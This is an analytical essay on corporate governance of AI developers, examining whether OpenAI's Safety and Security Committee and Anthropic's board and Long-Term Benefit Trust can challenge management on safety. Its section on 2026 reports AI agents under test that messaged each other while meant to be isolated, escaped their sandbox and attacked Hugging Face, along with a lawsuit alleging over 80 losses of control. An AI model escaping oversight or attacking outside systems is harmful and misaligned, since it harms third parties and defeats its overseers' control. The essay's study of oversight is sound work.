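Resnick, a law student, argues in *The Independence Illusion* that genuine independence is impossible because directors belong to the same elite networks as the managers who approve their appointment. Resnick cites the payments company Block, which spent $300 million on a struggling music service owned by a friend of its chief executive. A court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, though it called the purchase a terrible business decision. The example shows that a board can pass the legal test and still choose badly, but the general claim seems too strong, because the findings of Coles and colleagues on co-opted directors suggest that some directors are more compromised than others.

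### What studies of independent directors find

Researchers can rarely watch directors at work. They usually compare boards with different shares of outside directors and look for differences in profits or dismissals, as Adams and colleagues explain. An outside director is any director who isn't part of management, an even looser category than "independent director".

The results depend on what researchers measure. In 1988 Michael Weisbach found that boards with at least 60% outsiders were more likely than insider-dominated boards to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. This is fairly direct evidence that outsiders are more willing to act against management, at least when something has visibly gone wrong. But in a 1998 meta-analysis of 54 studies of board composition, Dan Dalton and colleagues found little sign of a relationship with financial performance. In 2002 Sanjai Bhagat and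 Bernard Black reported that American companies with low profits tended to appoint more independent directors, but found no evidence that this helped.

An average effect close to zero could mean that outside directors make no difference, or that they help some companies and harm others. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found evidence for the second explanation in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). They used rules from around the time of the Enron scandal that required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees. Companies that didn't comply had to change, and many added outsiders to their boards. Because regulators forced the change, it was less likely to reflect each company's own problems, which make the results of most board studies hard to interpret.

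Duchin and colleagues then divided the companies by how hard it was for an outsider to learn about them. They counted a company as easy to learn about if many financial analysts followed it and their profit forecasts were accurate and close together. After outsiders joined the board, performance improved at these companies but got worse at those that were hard to learn about, perhaps because the newcomers there diluted the influence of people who understood the business.

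Safety frameworks seem to be an extreme case of a subject that outsiders find hard to get information about. Financial analysts don't usually forecast how much a model will help someone make a pathogen, and much of the evidence is in the company's own test records. The study's results suggest that filling a safety committee with outsiders who know little about the subject could make its decisions worse. But the study measured profitability and market value, so it can't show whether the outsiders objected more. A board that held up a dangerous release might do badly on both measures. A developer can also make the information easier to get by giving directors the full test records, whereas the companies in the study had no equally simple way to make themselves easier to understand.

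### Four qualities in one person

Donald Hambrick, Vilmos Misangyi and Chuljin Park proposed in 2015 that a director is likely to monitor well only if she is independent of management, expert in the matter at hand, able to give it enough time, and motivated to act. In their "quad model," lacking any one of these qualities largely cancels the other three, and a board needs at least one director who has all four.

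Consider a safety committee of four on which each quality is present three times.

| Director | What is missing | Likely response to the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the threshold | Independence from the policy | Explains why the finding matters less than it seems |
| Retired hospital executive | Expertise | Suspects a problem but accepts management's assurance |
| University virologist with a laboratory to run | Time | Reads the summary and misses the small sample |
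| Former testing expert who enjoys the post and wants no trouble | Motivation | Sees the problem and says nothing |

The committee would look strong if its members' qualifications were simply counted, but no member both sees the problem and presses it. The author's row applies the model a little loosely, because Hambrick and colleagues were concerned with independence from managers, which she may have in full.

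One objection to the model is that directors talk to each other. The executive could ask the virologist to read the whole memo, and her answer might give him the confidence to object. Expertise and time seem fairly easy to share this way. Independence is harder to share, because the executive can't easily tell whether an expert's reassurance is based on the evidence or on her loyalties. The model is also a theory, so its claim that one missing quality cancels the rest is probably best read as a warning against spreading the four qualities too thinly across a board. The model does help explain the weak results on independence, since most of those studies measured only one of the four.

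### The shortage of independent experts

Until recently, people could learn to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in only a few places, mainly at the developers themselves. Many of the other places are nonprofits and government institutes that test models with the developers' cooperation, or university groups that accept the developers' money. Nobody appears to have counted the qualified people with no such connection to a developer, but there are probably few.

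Suppose a developer has 100 candidates for its safety committee. If half have expertise, half have no significant ties to a developer, half have time and half are motivated, and these qualities are unrelated, about six candidates will have all four. Now suppose only ten of the 50 experts have no significant ties. If half of those ten have time and half are motivated, only two or three candidates are left, and other developers may want them too.

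OpenAI made a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it appointed a former employee to its board and to the committee that oversees safety. He had led its alignment research (on making AI systems do what people intend) and left in 2021. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he had since founded a research nonprofit and advised the federal government's AI standards centre. A three-year limit on past employment would not stop him from counting as independent, because he had left five years earlier. He probably understands OpenAI's tests far better than most outside directors could, but he may also find it harder to criticise methods and people he worked with. We can't tell from his background alone which effect will be larger. Former employees sometimes leave because they disagree with a company, and some become its best-informed critics.

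If a rule excluded everyone with such a history, fewer directors could check what management told them, which would make them more dependent on it. But a rule that ignored history would allow a committee made up entirely of former colleagues. The exchanges' three-year limit is a compromise, but they designed it to address employment and financial ties. After three years away from a company, a director may have a weaker financial tie to it but still think about risk the same way.

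### Cognitive distance

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita draws lessons from the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove chief executive Sam Altman. He argues that directors of an AI company with a social purpose need more than independence from executives and investors. They also need cognitive distance, meaning they should see the risks of AI differently from the people who build it. According to Board Agenda, he suggests that the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little distance because it contained many AI experts, and that its successor, which had more conventional business people, may have had too little as well. He also wants boards to reward directors for time commitment and robust discussion, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

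Almandoz and Tilcsik's study of bank boards gives some support to using cognitive distance as a test of independence, since banks whose boards were dominated by bankers failed more often. This test would also address a weakness in the usual ones, because a director can have no financial tie to a developer and still share all of its assumptions.

But the OpenAI case doesn't fit Tallarita's point about experts well. The board that was supposedly too close to the developers dismissed the chief executive, which is about as forceful a challenge to management as a board can make. The decision didn't last, and people disagree about whether it was right, but the members' expertise evidently didn't make them deferential. AI experts also disagree with each other about risk at least as sharply as they disagree with outsiders. Two researchers with the same training can hold opposite views on whether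 a model could escape human control, so counting the experts on a board is a poor way to measure how alike its members think.

Distance can also make a director easier to mislead. Bart Nooteboom and colleagues found in 2007 that companies in technology alliances innovated most when their partners' knowledge was moderately different from their own. They learned nothing new from partners who were too similar and couldn't understand those who were too different. Boards are not alliances, but the same problem could well arise on a safety committee. The retired hospital executive's distance from the testing staff left him unable to answer them.

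Expertise and distance from developers conflict less if the company asks what a director needs to be expert in. A virologist from a public health laboratory may know nothing about training a language model and have no connection with any developer. She could still judge whether saving a trained biologist several weeks matters, which is most of the scientist's complaint. She would be much less able to judge whether the testers had drawn out everything the model could do, so the committee would still need someone who has tested models, and that person has quite possibly worked for a developer.

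## Has OpenAI's board been able to challenge management on safety?

OpenAI's directors have clashed with management more openly than those of any other AI developer. In 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within days. The company later gave a committee of directors the power to delay releases, and in 2025 two states made that power a condition of letting the company restructure. Lawsuits have revealed some of what directors did, but the committee keeps its proceedings confidential.

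### The dispute of 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's six directors still controlled the business. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and two other executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, held three of the seats. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for the company.

In October 2023 Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, published *Decoding Intentions* with two colleagues. The paper was about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT had seemed to set off. According to the *New York Times*, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner because any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight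 and federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman had a point, since directors normally raise such criticism in the boardroom. But Toner later said that the board had trouble getting accurate information. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes. For example, according to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

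On 17 November 2023 the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move towards profit. He said he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

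The outside directors had therefore relied on two other executives for much of what they knew about Altman. Within days, both had signed an employee letter demanding that the board resign. Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

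The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but has not published the full report. The lawyers concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. They also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

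Fried and Reiter, by contrast, describe the dismissal as "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because if directors believe that a chief executive has told them about safety reviews that never took place, they lose both their trust in him and their means of overseeing safety, whatever they think of any particular product.

Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a case of directors doing too much. The episode also shows that these directors had few options. They could ask questions, as Toner did about the three additions, or dismiss the chief executive, but they had no established way to delay a single release while they found out more. Even the legal power to dismiss him was not enough, because employees and investors could make the company almost worthless if the directors used it.

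### A committee reviews its own advice

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month Jan Leike, a leader of the company's safety research, had resigned. He accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards and develop them further within 90 days. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, led the committee. It also included Altman, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and five senior employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, bringing the committee to ten members, six of whom worked for OpenAI.

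The committee reported in September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it recommended, among other things, that it become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman kept their seats. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman, the chief executive, lost his seat, so he would no longer judge his own company's safeguards as a committee member. But all four directors on the new committee had served on the old one (Kolter had joined in August), so they would now oversee arrangements they had recommended.

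OpenAI also promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until staff had dealt with its concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, whose first version came out four days before the announcement. It presumably did so while Altman was still a member.

In its last recommendation, the committee called for a single framework covering safety and security, with "clearly defined success criteria" for releasing a model. OpenAI said that the committee would approve the framework.

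OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The committee approved it if OpenAI kept its promise and if that promise covered this framework, but OpenAI has published no account of the committee approving, changing or sending back the text. The revision dropped persuasion from the abilities that staff track under the framework. It also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A sceptical director might have questioned both changes, but there is no way to tell whether anyone did.

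The committee's members probably did not set the thresholds themselves. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group of employees that assesses "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies" and makes recommendations to management. Under the revised framework, this group also reviews proposed amendments before management decides on them. The committee may demand information and review the decision, and the board may reverse it. The members therefore seem closer to directors who vote on a framework than to directors who design one, so any attachment they have to particular thresholds should be weaker.

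OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more of a stake in the system around the thresholds than in the thresholds themselves. Its members recommended the committee's own role, a single framework, and a plan for outside testing and stronger security. If that system fails, they will have to judge their own advice, which is known as a self-review threat. They have also reviewed releases under the framework, so a review after an accident may cover decisions they cleared.

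### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October, the day before the restructuring took effect.

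Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety at the PBC, in both the development and the release of models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which quotes this wording, calls these powers the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, even though Not For Private Gain is a campaign by critics of the restructuring, including lawyers at the policy group Encode.

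The power to go beyond the thresholds is particularly useful to a director who helped set one. If the scientist in the opening example complained to a committee like this, it could require safeguards for a model that saves trained biologists weeks of work, even though the model was below the biological threshold. A director who had helped set that threshold could vote for the safeguards without saying that it was in the wrong place. But the threshold would still be lax when the next model arrived, and the committee would have to notice the problem again.

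The agreements also require the PBC's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance several interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits humanity. All the committee's own decisions count as safety and security issues.

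But a director who favours a release can usually use the mission to justify it. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders repair them, and a cautious company may worry that a less careful one will overtake it. A director could make either argument sincerely and be right, though both could also come more easily to someone who wants the company to grow. An attorney general would struggle to prove which motive decided a vote.

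The Foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 critics put it at close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation nearly $2 billion. The Foundation would also receive more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors don't receive any of this money themselves, but a lower valuation would leave the Foundation with less to give away, and its giving is part of how it pursues its mission.

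OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers, or explained what counts as a safety and security decision. The company did not answer when CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, which would be a strong check if different people sat on the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements allowed this overlap but barred the committee's chair from the PBC's board, although he may attend its meetings as an observer and see the safety information it receives. At least two Foundation directors, including the chair, had to be off the PBC's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes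 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Asianet Newsable reported that Vince would chair the audit committee as the company prepared to go public. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. They may be well suited to overseeing its accounts, but neither appointment reduced the overlap between the boards.

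OpenAI met the requirement in September, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The Foundation had eight directors at the end of 2025 and has appointed three more. If nobody has left since then, it now has eleven, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. The table shows the committee's members.

| Member | On the committee since | Role on the PBC's board | Relevant background |
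|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | August 2024 | Observer | Professor; co-founded a company that tests AI models |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Director | Runs Quora, whose chatbot service offers OpenAI's models; voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Director | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Former head of the National Security Agency |
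| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Observer | Led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 |

Three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards. They are supposed to ignore stockholders' interests when they halt a release, but consider those interests when they approve the company's budget. The agreements require them to attend yearly training on their two sets of duties. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could consistently keep the duties separate. A committee member who has heard at a PBC board meeting how much revenue depends on a release can hardly forget it when she reviews the safety tests.

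Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director this way would take about 90% of the shares that the Foundation does not own. A committee member might lose her PBC seat in such a vote, but the shareholders could not remove her from the Foundation's board.

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The terms that the critics list apply this requirement to the board and three of its committees, but set no similar test for the Safety and Security Committee. A director could therefore chair that committee despite a business tie to OpenAI that would count against him on the PBC's board.

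### What the committee did in 2026

Kolter said in a November 2025 interview that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential, but he answered the question under oath six months later.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused delays "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know which releases the committee delayed, when or why.

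This is the best evidence so far that directors at OpenAI challenge management on safety. It fits what researchers found in the Israeli board minutes, where directors asked for information far more often than they voted against the chief executive. Management's lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Asking to hold back a model for three days so that staff can finish a test is a much milder challenge than asking to cancel the release.

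The most serious safety failure of the year involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July, AI agents running on these models escaped from the environment where staff were testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's own reports and its staff's public statements. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its models had carried out the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

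OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether staff had told the committee about the earlier incidents. Staff may not have had to, because under the September 2024 arrangements the committee gets briefings on tests before major releases and reports on models after release, while these incidents involved models the company was still testing. The committee might have learned of them through regular contact with the safety teams, but only if someone on those teams thought the messages between agents were worth mentioning. It could also have demanded reports on such incidents, since its written authority covers development as well.

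It is also unclear who would have followed them up. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although the agreements oblige the PBC to provide the staff the Foundation needs. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which partly explains the emphasis, but the description is still odd because the nonprofit's committee can halt the PBC's releases.

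The committee's next test was GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is the highest in the Preparedness Framework and one OpenAI had never given a model before. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

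OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained no safeguards for a Critical model because the company had intended to write them before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework in response to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that Astra might be Critical. By 3 September, when Not For Private Gain published its review, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and classed Astra as Critical, but it had not updated the framework. The critics called the safeguards improvised. OpenAI could reply that it had slowed its training while it adopted strong safeguards, including isolated testing, restricted network access and more monitoring. Whether these safeguards work may matter more to the public than whether OpenAI recorded them in the framework.

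Because nobody had set rules in advance for what would make a Critical model safe enough, the committee had to judge Astra's safeguards without a standard that staff had agreed on before they knew the results. Its members could have objected that the company had promised to write those rules first. According to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. OpenAI began to roll the model out in early September, so the committee either cleared the release or chose not to stop it. Whether it objected to the missing rules or asked for changes is not public.

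Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. An effective committee might have brought this about, but managers might equally have made the decision themselves after seeing the tests. No public record appears to show which happened.

It is also unclear who began the revision of the framework. *Not For Private Gain* attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee. If the committee asked for the revision, it was willing to reopen a system it had recommended. If management proposed it after the attack, the committee may have gone a year and a half without pressing for an update to a document that still described the company's old structure.

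### Kolter's company and Christiano's past

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI models. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with Gray Swan to test whether people could trick its o3-mini model into giving harmful answers. The work gives Kolter practical knowledge that few directors have. But he also heads the committee that judges OpenAI's safety tests, and a company he co-founded has supplied one of them. There appears to be no public information on how much of Gray Swan he owns or whether he steps aside when the committee considers its results.

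The tie could bias him in either direction. A testing company may not want to annoy a large customer, but it also gains if developers have to test more. Requiring him to leave the room when the committee discussed Gray Swan's work would deal with the narrow conflict with few drawbacks, although the committee would lose one of its most expert members for that discussion.

Christiano is the former employee whose appointment illustrated the shortage of independent experts. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. He publicly defended METR's idea of frontier safety policies but argued that governments would still need to regulate. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, until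 he left for a government post in 2024.

He contributed to the idea behind safety frameworks but left OpenAI before it published one. He should find it easy to say that OpenAI's biological threshold is in the wrong place. He may find it harder to conclude that thresholds and tests are the wrong way to control dangerous models, because he has publicly argued for them. The committee's other four members have overseen OpenAI's safeguards since 2024. He had no part in decisions about those safeguards, so he is the best placed of the five to review the Hugging Face attack.

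His government work creates a separate conflict. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US Department of Commerce. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps his role at OpenAI from influencing the government's decisions, but the government also loses his help with the work he knows best. Financial News (2026) reported that the appointment added to suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation.

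Christiano (2026) publicly criticised the industry in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that he did not think AI developers, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were rough personal estimates.

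Some press reports presented Christiano's remarks as a complaint about OpenAI itself, as in Raj's headline, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano had written that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices in particular. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the committee, the board and the company's leaders took the risks.

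Toner's colleagues discussed removing her after she published a much milder criticism, whereas the Foundation praised Christiano as "an independent voice" and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. The comparison is imperfect, because he had only just joined and OpenAI chose him knowing his views. But it suggests that the company now sees some value in an openly critical director, if only because it was under heavy scrutiny after the attack.

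His statement may also make it easier for him to object later. Having told the public that the risk is too high, he would embarrass himself by approving a weak safeguard. The wish to look consistent might make a framework's author defend it, but it pushes him towards caution. However, he has one vote in five, and no vote on the PBC's board. In his statement he asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders cannot yet judge the committee by that standard.

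### The California lawsuit and the outside assessors

California's attorney general sued both the PBC and the Foundation on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI has refused to hand over details of all the incidents. The court has not ruled on these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, that it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

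If the figure of 80 is right and staff reported those incidents to the committee as they happened, its members had repeated warnings, and OpenAI should be able to show what they did in response. If staff did not, the committee could hardly have challenged management over the incidents.

In the same week, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the organisations will be able to see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to question the staff responsible. METR, for instance, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run, the kind of work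 that the committee's pre-release briefings may miss.

The assessors could give part-time directors much of the independent information they lack, if their findings go to the committee before managers summarise them. OpenAI plans to publish reports from the assessments, so directors will at least see what the public sees. But a published report may come too late to stop a release. Christiano, one of the committee's two technical experts, would also be judging the work of METR, which grew out of his own organisation.

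California's lawsuit may also show what the committee knew. Musk's case revealed Sutskever's memo and the committee's two requests for delay, neither of which OpenAI had volunteered. California has named the Foundation, which includes the committee, as a defendant, so the state has good reason to ask for the committee's minutes and for whatever staff told the committee between May and July.

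## Can Anthropic's board and trust challenge a policy written by its founders?

The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 still run it, and two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board that approves changes to its responsible scaling policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board, so it is the main source of directors who don't owe their seats to the founders. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, used to help choose Anthropic's directors as a trustee.

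Anthropic rewrote its voting rules when it went public. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). None of them gained much say over the scaling policy, because the founders and the trust divided nearly all of the control between themselves.

### Who elects whom

Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against profit, but normally only shareholders can vote them out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason the legal form was not enough. The company wanted directors who would answer to someone other than investors.

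The trust's powers grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. They would be able to elect a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the board would have to notify them before making certain major decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes.

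Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including elections for directors whom the trust does not elect | No |
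| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally has no other vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Founder LLC gives each founder one vote, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can direct its 50.1% share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The two Amodeis are therefore a minority among the founders, and in principle the other five, all of whom work for Dario Amodei, could vote him off the board.

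The founders also gained influence over a seat that investors used to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as they stood in early October. Holders of ordinary shares elected the two Amodeis, holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the other four. Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares when a company goes public, so the founders, with their 50.1%, presumably now decide who holds Razavi's seat.

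Press accounts disagree about the trust's seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates a seventh, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Anthropic states in the filing that the trust's directors make up a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four. The two descriptions fit together if the seventh director is one of the trust's four but the trust needs the committee's consent for that seat. (The same article puts the founders' share of the vote at 51%, but the filing gives 50.1%.)

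This makes the nominating committee unusually important. Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Head Topics reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. Either way, a founder has some say over who fills the seat most likely to decide a dispute with the founders. Anthropic has not used the exemption for its audit and pay committees, which have only independent directors.

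### What happens if the two sides disagree

Suppose the scientist from the earlier examples works at Anthropic. He persuades the trust's directors that the company should hold back a model that saves trained biologists weeks of work, but the founders want to release it. The table shows how the board would split if most directors voted with whoever elected them.

| Board | Votes to stop the release | Votes against | Result |
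|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | The board stops it |
| The seventh director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | It goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | It goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty, but one of the directors elected by the founders' vote disagrees with them | 4 | 2 | The board stops it |

The trust can replace three directors at any time, but three votes are not enough. It needs the committee's consent to remove the seventh director, so it could not threaten to do so if that director sided with the founders. The founders could not easily remove the seventh director either, so that person may be freer than anyone else on the board to judge a dispute on its merits. But both sides must first accept the person, which probably rules out anyone with a record of opposing either of them.

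An empty seat matters for the same reason. When loops wrote, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The rules at the time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust had the right to elect a majority but could not have won a vote with only its own directors' support. If the chief executive kept that power after the flotation, an empty seat would let the founders' side approve its own proposals as well as block others. Without the deciding vote, a tie would leave the existing policy in place.

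Directors rarely divide so neatly. The board minutes from Israel suggest that most disagreements never reach a vote, and a trust-elected director may sincerely agree with the founders. The count matters mainly because all the directors know it. A founder who expects to lose 4–3 has a reason to offer a compromise before the vote, such as another month of testing.

Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out, so they can't rewrite a threshold or stop a release. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they would have to work through the directors they elect. Even if the board then dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board.

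### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed in October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust elected both.

Narasimhan trained as a doctor and has spent his career in drug development. He may be among the outside directors at AI developers best prepared to judge whether it matters that a model saves a biologist several weeks. Liddell has been the chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, so he knows how large companies manage risk. Neither has made a career of testing AI models, so they would probably have to rely on staff or outside experts to tell them whether the testers had found everything the model could do. Narasimhan also has a very large company to run, and if he misses a meeting,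 Liddell is the only committee member present.

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a board can give a committee nearly all its powers or limit it to advising. OpenAI's committee can halt a release on its own. The Reuters report on Anthropic's filing names the members of Anthropic's committee but doesn't mention such a power. If the committee can only advise, Narasimhan and Liddell would need at least two more votes to stop a release that the other directors supported.

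Directors would also have to act quickly. Under version 2.2 of the scaling policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had the safeguards it needed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the evidence and any feedback from inside and outside experts with the board and the trust. This gave directors better information than a summary would have, but a release would still go ahead unless they intervened. A worried director would have had to organise colleagues against a decision that management had already made, whereas a board that must approve each release can delay one simply by asking for more time.

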